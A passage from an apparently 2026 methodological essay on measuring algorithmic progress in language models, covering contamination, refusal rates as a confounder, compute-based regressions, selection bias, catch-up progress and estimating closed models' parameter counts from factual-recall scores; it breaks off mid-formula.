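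Whether to adjust for such preparation depends on the purpose of the estimate. If a researcher wants to know how well a new model answers questions as released, better preparation is part of the improvement, and adjusting for it would understate progress. Someone estimating how much knowledge or reasoning ability fits into a given number of parameters should treat it as a confounder. Developers rarely disclose enough for a researcher to measure preparation and add it to the regression. Giving every model the same fine-tuning avoids the need to measure it, but requires access to the weights and suitable training data for every task.

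### Leaked test questions

Training on the test task will improve a model's performance even on questions it has never seen. This differs from contamination, in which test questions or their answers enter the training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer it has seen and still fail on a new question of the same kind.

A model that had memorized ARC answers should do well with or without a list of options. The newer models led only when they saw the options, which suggests that they had practiced the format rather than memorized the answers. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice set from the MMLU experiment also removed their lead on ARC and HellaSwag, although that set was not designed for either test.

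Contamination can still bias a time trend upward, because a model trained after a benchmark's publication is more likely to have seen it. Suppose newer models have memorized 10 percent of the questions on a test where they would otherwise score 60 percent. They gain 10 percent of the 40 points they would have missed, or 4 points. If the memorized share grows from zero to 10 percent over two years, the bias is 4/24 ≈ 0.17 points a month, more than Li's whole estimate for factual recall.

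Researchers can seldom correct for this with an indicator variable. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most language models have no public statistics on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it without the training data. Writing new questions is more practical. Li estimates that the IKP pipeline could generate a set about different people and places in a few hours. Testing old and new models on both sets would show whether the newer models had an unusual advantage on the published questions.

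### Refusals that hide knowledge

Contamination and test practice tend to make progress look faster, but refusals can make it look slower. On IKP, a model that starts refusing more questions loses points on each one it would have answered correctly.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent, 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions, compared with 15 percent for 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives fifth-tier results for both and for some later Claude models, all run without reasoning. The refusal rates for the later models are approximate.

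| Model | Overall score | Correct, tier 5 | Refused, tier 5 | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.6 | 77% | 15% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 15% | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.8 | 28% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 70% | 15% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5 | 77% | 16% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6 | 59% | 36% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 41% | 55% | 91% |

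Li writes that 3.7 Sonnet bluffed where Sonnet 4 refused, but the older model's answers were mostly correct. The simplest explanation for the drop is that Anthropic made Sonnet 4 more cautious, though a model that had learned fewer facts and declined the remaining questions could produce the same results. Sonnet 4's fifth-tier answers are consistent with it having learned anywhere from 15 to 99 percent of the facts.

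Reasoning mode narrows that range a little. With reasoning on, the same weights answered 34 percent of the fifth-tier questions correctly and only 2 percent wrongly, so they contain at least some of the answers that Sonnet 4 did not give in standard mode. Accuracy on attempted questions is not a good substitute for the overall score, because models attempt different questions, and a model that often declines to answer will tend to attempt the ones it is most likely to get right.

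The omitted-variable formula gives a rough estimate of the possible bias. If refusals caused the whole 21.5-point drop, each additional percentage point of fifth-tier refusals would lower the overall score by 21.5/70 ≈ 0.31 points. If refusals also rose by 1 percentage point a month at fixed model size, the estimated time coefficient would be 0.31 too low, and Li's estimate of 0.13 would correspond to a real gain of 0.44 points a month.

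Claude models are not in Li's trend regression, however, because Anthropic does not publish their weights. Among open models, refusals have not risen consistently. The share of fifth-tier questions left unanswered was about 20 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 29 percent for V3.2 and 7 percent for V4-Flash. For Google's models, it rose from almost zero with Gemma 3 27B to 13 percent with Gemma 4 31B.

Li's removal of the penalty for wrong answers provides further, weaker evidence on whether growing caution hides capability gains. If newer open models had increasingly replaced wrong answers with refusals, removing the penalty should have lowered the time coefficient, but the coefficient rose. This does not support the idea that caution hides a large gain, but it does not rule out hidden gains either, because Li's other changes to the test and sample may explain the rise.

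Refusals mainly affect tests with open-ended answers, such as IKP and SimpleQA, because a model usually picks one of the options on a multiple-choice test. If newer models refuse more often, the trend on these factual tests would be flatter, while practice with the multiple-choice format would make the trend on MMLU steeper. These two effects could produce much of the pattern that Li attributes to a difference between facts and procedures.

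Adding the refusal rate to the regression would be a poor correction, because models also refuse when they don't know the answer. If newer models knew more and refused less as a result, the control would remove some of the progress the researcher wanted to measure. A better approach is to run the test twice with different instructions. Li's questions about computer scientists include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person, and models differ in how readily they admit this. The researcher could keep that instruction in the first run and ask for a best guess on every question in the second. If the time coefficient is much higher in the second run, refusals were hiding gains in the first.

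## Training compute, developer effects and selection

Two models with the same number of parameters can be trained very differently. A developer can train one of them on ten times as much text, choose that text more carefully, or use a larger model to generate some of it. In a regression of capability on parameter count and release date, any trend in these choices over time becomes part of the coefficient on release date.

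### What parameter count leaves out

The number of training tokens is the easiest omitted variable to measure. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens and, nine months later, Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If scores rise by 8 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, this change alone adds 7 points to the scores of Meta's models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, or 0.78 points a month.

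Data quality is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimated its effect by training small models on every combination of seven training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest amount of compute they tested, 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes was equivalent to using about 15 times as much, well below the product of 44, so the two gains seem to overlap. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to store lower-quality text too.

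Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The student benefits from the teacher's training, but its parameter count and training compute don't reflect that. As teachers improve, students of a fixed size can improve too, even if nobody finds a better way to train a model from scratch.

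Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, such as teaching it to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct solutions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. According to Epoch AI, no existing estimate of progress fully captures post-training, because developers publish so little about it.

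### Replacing parameters with training compute

Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for training compute gives

log(compute) = log(6) + log(parameters) + log(tokens)

Regressing capability on log compute and date controls for the growth in training tokens. The date coefficient then measures the gain over time at fixed compute. If the regression uses parameter count instead of compute, the coefficient measures the gain at fixed model size, which includes any gain from training on more tokens.

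Compute is a restrictive control, however, because it gives parameters and tokens the same coefficient. That could be badly wrong for factual recall, where the number of parameters may set a limit that longer training cannot raise. A researcher who knows both quantities can fit

score = b₀ + b₁ · log(parameters) + b₂ · log(tokens) + b₃ · date

Compute is a sufficient measure of scale if b₁ = b₂, and parameter count is sufficient if b₂ = 0. Neither measure accounts for data quality, distillation or post-training, so b₃ still includes their effects if they change over time.

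Training compute for an MoE model is calculated from its active parameters, even though its total parameter count is the best size measure for a recall test.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson measure scale by compute in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. Their data cover 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They excluded ten reasoning models because the compute figures leave out the computation used to answer questions.

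The outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for random guessing and converted to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so equal steps in log compute can have equal effects even when scores approach 0 or 100 percent. The regression is

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + error

The first of the three periods, October 2022 to September 2023, is the baseline. The second runs to June 2024 and the third to March 2025. Ten large developers each have their own indicator, and the others fall into three groups by the average compute of their models.

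The compute coefficient is 0.789. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.789 ≈ 2.2, which would raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent.

To express a period effect as a gain in efficiency, let M be the factor by which an early developer would have had to multiply its compute to get the same improvement. Then

0.789 · log₁₀(M) = 0.692

where 0.692 is the coefficient for the last period. This gives

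M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

The midpoints of the first and last periods are between 19 and 20 months apart, so the factor is equivalent to about 3.5 a year. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the 95 percent interval for M runs from about 2 to 25.

The result also depends heavily on the sample. The table shows the coefficients with standard errors in brackets, and the last column gives M for the final period.

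| Sample | Models | Log compute | Middle period | Last period | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.702 (0.182) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.152 (0.203) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | −0.240 (0.317) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.748 (0.148) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 |

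Among the major developers, the efficiency factor is only 2.2, and the period effect is too imprecise to rule out zero. With standard errors clustered by developer across ten developers, the 95 percent interval for the period effect runs from about −0.21 to 0.83, which corresponds to an efficiency factor between 0.6 and 9 at the estimated compute coefficient.

The factor of 51 for the larger models comes partly from dividing by a small compute coefficient. At the full-sample coefficient of 0.789, the same period effect of 0.799 would give a factor of 10. The smaller coefficient might be real, but random errors in recorded compute would also produce it, and many of the compute figures for large closed models are third-party estimates.

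Mertens and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in scores each variable explains. Compute accounts for 32 percent in the full sample, and shared progress over time for 3 to 10 percent, depending on the sample. Progress could be fast and still explain only a small share, because release dates span just two and a half years, while compute differs by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

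### Three periods or a straight line

The coefficients for the middle and last periods are nearly equal, at 0.702 and 0.692. Taken literally, they mean that efficiency rose almost eightfold between the first and middle periods and then stopped rising. A straight line through the three period effects, each placed at the midpoint of its period, has a slope equivalent to a 3.6-fold gain per year. This line implies a further 2.6-fold gain between the middle and last periods, where the coefficients show none.

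Three points are too few to establish that progress stopped. The two coefficients have standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13, and an error of 0.2 in the difference between them would change the implied gain by a factor of 1.8. The major-developer sample also shows a different pattern, a nearly linear rise of about 0.15 from each period to the next.

Mertens and colleagues refitted the equation with quarterly indicators, and again with linear and squared terms for the month of release. The developer effects and the shares of variation hardly changed. These checks support their conclusions about developers but do not establish the shape of the time trend.

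Period indicators treat all models released within a period as simultaneous. If the larger models in a period also tend to be the newer ones, the compute coefficient will include some of the progress within that period, and M will be too low. Shorter periods reduce this problem but leave fewer models in each. A researcher with enough data can fit a straight line first and then add indicators to see whether any period departs from it.

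### What developer effects change

As in Sturgeon and Chan's refits of Li's data, developer effects prevent a false trend when unusually efficient developers enter the sample late, but they can also remove real progress from the estimate. If a new company with better methods releases all its models in the last period, its advantage is included in its developer effect and adds nothing to the time trend. The time coefficient then describes how much established developers improved, which may be less than the field as a whole improved.

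The estimated differences between developers are large. Relative to the group of small developers, Microsoft's coefficient of 1.407 corresponds to an efficiency factor of about 60, and DeepSeek's 0.282 to a factor of 2.3. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which it trained largely on text written by other models, so distillation probably accounts for a good deal of its factor. Developer effects can absorb part of an omitted variable like data quality, but only the part that stays constant for each developer. After the adjustment, models from the same major developer still show a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

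### Fine-tunes and mixture-of-experts models in the data

Mertens and colleagues found training-token counts for 211 base models, which appear in 770 rows of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The other 559 rows are mainly fine-tunes, which are existing models that somebody trained a little further, so most of the 770 rows are not separately trained models.

A fine-tuned model is usually listed with its base model's token count but its own upload date. If someone fine-tunes a 2023 model in late 2024 and its score rises, the gain looks like progress at fixed compute. If the score doesn't rise, models from late 2024 look less efficient, because an old model is counted as a new one. The net bias could be in either direction. Using the base model's date and adding an indicator for fine-tunes would remove most of it.

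The standard errors allow for correlation among models from the same developer, but they may miss correlation between developers. Developers outside the ten major ones account for 687 of the 809 rows. If the dataset assigns a fine-tune to whoever uploaded it, models from many of these developers will share weights that Meta or Alibaba trained. Clustering by base model as well as by developer would account for both kinds of correlation.

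The handling of MoE models probably makes progress look slower. The paper does not discuss them, but it lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 operations. That model has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ (10^25.8) operations with total parameters and 3.3 × 10²⁴ (10^24.5) with active ones, so the listed figure evidently uses the total count and is about 18 times too high. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

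An 18-fold overstatement raises a model's predicted log-odds by 0.789 × log₁₀(18) ≈ 1.0, so the model looks much less efficient than it is. If 5 percent of the rows in the last period had errors of this size and the earlier periods had none, the last coefficient would be about 0.05 too low, and correcting it would raise M from 7.5 to 8.7. The effect could be larger among the major developers, whose sample contains fewer small dense fine-tunes.

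### An earlier design based on effective compute

The study behind Epoch AI's estimate of an eight-month halving time takes a different approach. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, begin with a scaling law for loss and let each unit of scale become more productive over time:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

Effective parameters are actual parameters multiplied by an exponential function of the date, and effective tokens follow the same pattern with a separate growth rate. If T_N and T_D are the two doubling times, effective compute doubles every

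T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective tokens every 15, effective compute would double every 8.6 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is equivalent to the compute falling by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The data cover 2012 to 2023 and measure how well each language model predicts text from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, a collection mainly of news articles. Ho and colleagues also compared around 90 versions of their statistical model. Pooling the ten that best predicted the results of language models left out of the fitting widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

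They included at most three models from any one research paper, which limits the repetition that affects the leaderboard data. To test whether the rate of progress had changed, they added an indicator for models published after a cutoff year. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference, but the data were too sparse to detect modest changes. As in the later compute regression, better data and better algorithms both count as progress.

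### When developers choose compute according to quality

Ho and colleagues assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how estimates can be biased if this assumption is false. Developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for, so scale may be correlated with the quality of the methods. Researchers cannot observe that quality, and controlling for scale and date does not remove the bias.

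The correlation could be positive, because companies with the best engineers may also have the most data and compute. It could also be negative, because a company whose methods already put it ahead may see no need for an expensive run, while a weaker competitor spends heavily to catch up.

Whitfill works through the case in which dataset size is the only measure of scale. In natural-log units, let g be the true yearly growth in the quality of methods and q the yearly growth in dataset size. Let s be the slope of quality on dataset size among models from the same date. Whitfill's result can then be written as

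estimated rate = (g − q · s) / (1 + s)

provided that s is greater than −1. If g is 0.45, datasets double every year (q ≈ 0.7) and s is 0.2, the estimate is 0.26. If s is −0.2, it is 0.74. When quality and scale rise together, part of the benefit of better methods goes into the scale coefficient. Growth in scale then seems to explain more of the improvement than it really does, which leaves less for the date.

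Whitfill also ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the earlier study, assuming a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. Differences in quality were assumed to be normally distributed and unrelated to date, with a standard deviation of half the average cumulative progress in the sample. The regression gave 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on the assumed spread in quality.

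Evidence on the actual sign is indirect. Controlled experiments that keep methods the same give an exponent β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, a value nine times too small could make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting an error of that size would lengthen an eight-month halving time to about six years. The two exponents could also differ for other reasons, such as the much smaller scale of many models in the historical data. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, nevertheless describes the criticism in the Epoch AI post as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

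Developer effects remove the bias from lasting differences between companies, but not the bias from a company's decision to spend more on its most promising new method. Whitfill recommends running experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or using an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their methods. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might qualify.

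The same argument applies to regressions on parameter count. Developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter than large ones, which makes s negative. If a tenfold increase in parameters in Li's sample brings only an eightfold increase in effective size because the larger models are trained less thoroughly, s is about −0.1. Log size in the sample grows by 0.057 a month, so the bias in the time coefficient would be about 16 × 0.1 × 0.057 ≈ 0.09 points a month. A bias of this size could account for most of Li's estimate of 0.13, though nobody has measured s for these models.

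### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All the regressions so far assume that progress helps small and large models equally. To relax this assumption, a researcher can add an interaction between scale and date:

score = b₀ + b₁ · log(scale) + b₂ · date + b₃ · log(scale) · date

The trend is then b₂ + b₃ · log(scale), so it can be flat for small models and steep for large ones. Subtracting the sample average from log scale before fitting makes b₂ the trend for a model of average log scale.

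*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides experimental evidence for a positive b₃. It compares small transformers and LSTMs trained with different amounts of compute. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Most other changes, such as new activation functions and position encodings, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and these reductions did not seem to depend on scale.

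The gains since 2012 multiply to about 3,360 when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training tokens, account for 88 percent of this on a log scale. However, the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in the measured slopes would change the total considerably.

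If gains do depend on scale, a regression without the interaction can show progress when only compute has changed. Suppose that scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute for models from year 0, and 14 points for models from years 4 and 8, after everyone adopts a new architecture. Each group of models covers an equally wide range of compute, and average compute grows 100-fold every four years. A fit with one compute slope and three period indicators estimates the slope at 12.7, the average of 10, 14 and 14. Between years 4 and 8, compute growth alone raises scores by 28 points. The fitted slope accounts for only 25.3 of these points, so the other 2.7 look like progress beyond the effect of compute.

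Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that models with a single efficiency multiplier are misspecified for this reason. They cite estimates of 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scales. In their extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms have no effect until T increases. They also suggest that causation may run the other way, with developers having found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, and that developers could look for methods suited to small budgets if compute stopped growing.

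Evidence from existing models is mixed. Mertens and colleagues added interactions between log compute and period, and found coefficients of 0.128 for the middle period and 0.160 for the last, neither statistically significant. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an important interaction. If the true coefficient for the last period were 0.160, the efficiency gain by then would be six times as large for a model at the 95th percentile of compute as for one at the 5th.

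*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families by time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. The logarithm of time horizon rose with log compute at about the same rate in both families, as it would if better methods helped equally at every scale. The test is weak, though, because it covers two families released within a few months of each other, and the largest scale-dependent changes came years earlier.

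Different kinds of progress may also interact with scale in opposite directions. Better architectures seem to help more at large scale, whereas Patel and Han expect data filtering to help less. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the year before its post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. In Li's recall data, the time coefficient was higher without the six smallest models, which is consistent with faster progress among larger ones. An interaction term between size and date would test this directly, but estimating it would require a sample with enough old large models and new small ones.

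### Catching up and moving the frontier

A compute regression estimates the efficiency gain of a typical model. Some researchers instead estimate how quickly the least training compute needed to reach an old score falls, which is called catch-up progress. Catch-up progress can be much faster than frontier progress, which is the contribution of better methods to the best score anyone has reached.

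*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a ten-benchmark index, it selects every model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to log compute against date. The median line implies that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by the author, gives about 60-fold.

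Individual lines show reductions of 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and each is based on two to eight models. Because every new entry must use less compute than the last, the method cannot detect a rise. Commenters suggested that a few inefficient early models might explain the result, but dropping two of them, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. Two objections are harder to answer. Later models include more reasoning models, which use extra computation after training, and more models that their developers prepared for the benchmarks. The author forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

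Data from Mertens and colleagues show why catch-up tends to exceed the average trend. Among the major developers, the least compute used to reach an adjusted MMLU-Pro score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. Shared progress between the periods contributes a factor of 7.5, and the difference between NVIDIA's and Google's developer effects contributes a factor of 10, slightly more than enough to explain the rest. Moreover, NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on that model's outputs. The recorded 10^21.4 operations correspond to only about 100 billion training tokens, so they evidently exclude the larger model's training. Much of the 50-fold reduction was therefore available only to a developer that already had a larger model.

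*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the estimated decline in the price of running models also depends on which models are included. It regressed the log price of completing a benchmark on performance and date. Including every model, rather than only those with the best performance for their price, cut the estimated yearly decline by almost half. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest performance group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so a single date coefficient would describe neither group well.

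Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the improvement at the frontier to compute. Log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods. Growth in compute alone would have added 2.9 and shared progress another 0.7, but GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which offset part of these gains. Because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without models of unpublished size, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period.

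That check has the MoE problem described above. DeepSeek-V3's score of 73.2 percent is 1.84 log-odds above Llama 2 70B's 30.2 percent. Compute explains 1.5 of that difference (about 80 percent) if the formula uses total parameters, but only 0.5 (about a quarter) if it uses active parameters with the same compute coefficient. The claim that scale dominates at the frontier therefore depends either on outside estimates for closed models or on a compute figure that is 18 times too high.

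*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests more directly whether the best score at a given level of compute has changed. Using about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to 2026, it fits upper limits to the scores of earlier models and checks whether later models stay within them. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models above the limit was within 2 percentage points of what the fit predicted. In mathematics, the limit kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same amount of pretraining compute.

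## Models whose size is not published

A regression on size and date needs a size for every model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. A researcher can either drop these models or enter estimated sizes.

Excluding models whose size is not published removes much of the frontier. Li tested 201 models but had sizes for only the 100 in the trend regression. The best of those, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on, scored 77.3 percent, while GPT-5.5, whose size is not published, scored 82.6 percent. The smaller sample can still give a sound estimate for open-weight models, but it may not describe the whole field if closed developers get a different amount of capability from each parameter. The time coefficient would also be too low if the fastest-improving developers were the ones that stopped publishing sizes, because slower developers would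 make up more of the recent sample.

Estimated sizes keep the frontier in the sample but add error, and the kind of error depends on where the estimates come from.

### Speed, price and published guesses

Serving speed gives a rough limit on size, because a chip has to read the active weights from memory each time it generates a token:

active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

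Suppose a provider's server reads 20 terabytes a second and produces 100 tokens a second for each user. It can read at most 200 gigabytes per token, which is 200 billion parameters at one byte each or 400 billion at half a byte. Outsiders rarely know the hardware or the number of bytes per parameter. Some providers also generate several tokens per read, which would allow a larger model at the same speed. Li puts the uncertainty of such size estimates at a factor of two or more.

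Price also indicates size, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run, but profit margins differ between companies. Serving costs also fall over time, so a researcher who converts prices to sizes at a fixed rate will underestimate the size of newer models and mistake part of the effect of size for progress at fixed size. Both methods mainly measure active parameters, so a researcher studying factual recall would also have to guess the ratio of total to active parameters, which ranges from about 10 to 69 among recent open models.

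Alan D. Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of more than 800 models, guesses unpublished sizes from prices, benchmark gains, the computing power available to each company, comparisons with open models, rumors, and private information. An entry of 2 trillion parameters in his table means about 1 to 3 trillion, though a wider range would extend to 4 trillion.

Different methods can disagree by more than their stated errors suggest. Thompson cites an estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI that OpenAI's o1 has around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. Li's current formula gives about 1.3 trillion, with a range from 0.4 to 4.1 trillion, so the two ranges meet only at about 400 billion.

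Some methods provide only a lower limit on a model's size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well a model continues texts that almost every training set contains, such as classical literature and religious works. A lower limit can rule out guesses that are too small, but it cannot replace a parameter count in the regression.

### Inverting the line of score against size

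Li estimates closed models' sizes from their scores on the IKP test of obscure facts. The method first fits a line to 93 open models of known size:

A = α · log₁₀(N) + β

A is the score as a fraction and N is total parameters in billions. Solving for N gives

N = 10^((A − β)/α)

The fitted values are α = 0.159 and β = 0.242. For GPT-5.5, with a score of 0.826, the formula gives 10^(0.584/0.159) = 10^3.67, or about 4,700 billion parameters.

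A difference of one percentage point in score changes the size estimate by 16 percent, and the open models typically lie about 5 points above or below the line. Dividing that scatter by the slope gives a standard deviation of about 0.31 in log₁₀ size. If the errors are normally distributed, 90 percent of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.51 log₁₀ units, which is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The 90 percent band for GPT-5.5 therefore runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

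To check the method, Li removed each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the removed model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three. Some errors were much larger, such as the fivefold overestimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The band is probably too narrow for closed models. Li excluded outliers from the calibration, such as models that refuse unusually often or that lost knowledge in later training. This leaves 93 of the 100 models in the trend regression and raises R² from 0.81 to 0.91. With all 100 models, the band would be a factor of five to six in either direction. Researchers can identify an open model as an outlier by comparing its score with its known size, but they cannot screen closed models this way.

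### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

Estimates for GPT-5.5 have varied more than sixfold, although all three in the table use the same basic method.

| Estimate | Wrong answer | Tier scores floored at zero | Questions | Size (trillions) | 90% band (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | Yes | 1,400 | 9.7 | 3.2–28.7 |
| Sturgeon and Chan | −1 | No | 1,269 | 1.5 | 0.3–8.3 |
| Li, current version | 0 | No effect | 1,311 | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |

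The floor has the largest effect. It lifts the scores of small models much more than those of large ones, which flattens the line. On Li's current data with a one-point penalty, a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 without it. A closed model that scores 10 points above an open one would seem four times as large with the floor and 2.2 times as large without it.

Sturgeon and Chan removed the floor and also dropped 131 questions, mostly because several people or places shared the name in the question. A model could lose a point for correctly describing one computer scientist when the answer key described another. These questions were mainly in the harder tiers, which best distinguish large models from one another. Sturgeon and Chan took the drop in GPT-5.5's estimated size to 1.5 trillion parameters as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices,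 and did not present the new figure as the model's true size.

Li agreed in a reply, writing that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models and that the paper should have reported a range. Li also listed estimates for 12 combinations of penalty, floor and calibration sample, which ran from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Li had chosen the original settings because they gave a high R² among open models.

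A high R² is a poor guide to whether the estimates for individual models are reliable. In the current version, R² stays between 0.91 and 0.94 for penalties from zero to two points, as long as the floor applies, but some individual estimates change two- or threefold. The penalty can even change which of two models appears larger. Without a penalty, the estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a two-point penalty, they are 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1, which guesses readily, and 1.5 trillion for Opus 4.7, which refuses more often.

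Li now uses no penalty, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. This leaves fewer settings to adjust, but it does not make the estimate correct. Even without a penalty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.6 trillion parameters on the first version's data and 4.7 trillion on the current data, so the changes to the questions and the calibration sample also affect the result. The published band covers the scatter of models around one line but not the uncertainty about which line to use.

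Researchers can check some of these choices using Stanford AIMS's *IKP* page, which provides 170 models' answers to individual questions. They can recompute scores without disputed questions, but because the page counts refusals as wrong, they cannot use its data to measure the effect of penalizing wrong answers but not refusals.

### Extrapolating above a trillion parameters

Most of the leading closed models fall in a size range where Li's line is based on few data points. The calibration sample has several versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 at about 1 trillion parameters, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is clearly larger. V4-Pro is also an unreliable calibration point, because its score depends heavily on reasoning mode.

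The line must also flatten at some point, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. GPT-5.5 scores at least 95 percent in each of the first five tiers. A model ten times its size would need another 111 points, summed over the seven tiers, to stay on the line. GPT-5.5 has only about 123 points left to gain, 113 of them in the two hardest tiers. The slope comes mostly from smaller models, which gain many of their points in easier tiers. If the line is already flattening near GPT-5.5's score, Li's estimate is too low.

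One official disclosure allows a check in this range. According to Thompson, xAI's chief executive said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion. Li's current line gives about 2 trillion for both Grok-3 and Grok-4, a third too low but well within the band. Thompson had listed both at 3 trillion before the announcement. These results are encouraging, but because the two models share a base, they amount to little more than one test.

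Newer open models can provide better calibration points. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to release its weights by July 27. The company unveiled the full system that day, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026). In October, Mistral released the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

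Li's line predicts a score of about 79 percent for Kimi K3. A much lower score would suggest that the trend flattens above 1 trillion parameters. Since individual models' scores often differ from the line by 5 points, researchers would need several models of this size, preferably from different developers, to measure the slope there.

### How errors in size affect the time coefficient

Suppose a researcher enters estimated sizes in a regression on some other benchmark. In the classical error model, each recorded log size is the true value plus a random error:

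recorded log size = true log size + u

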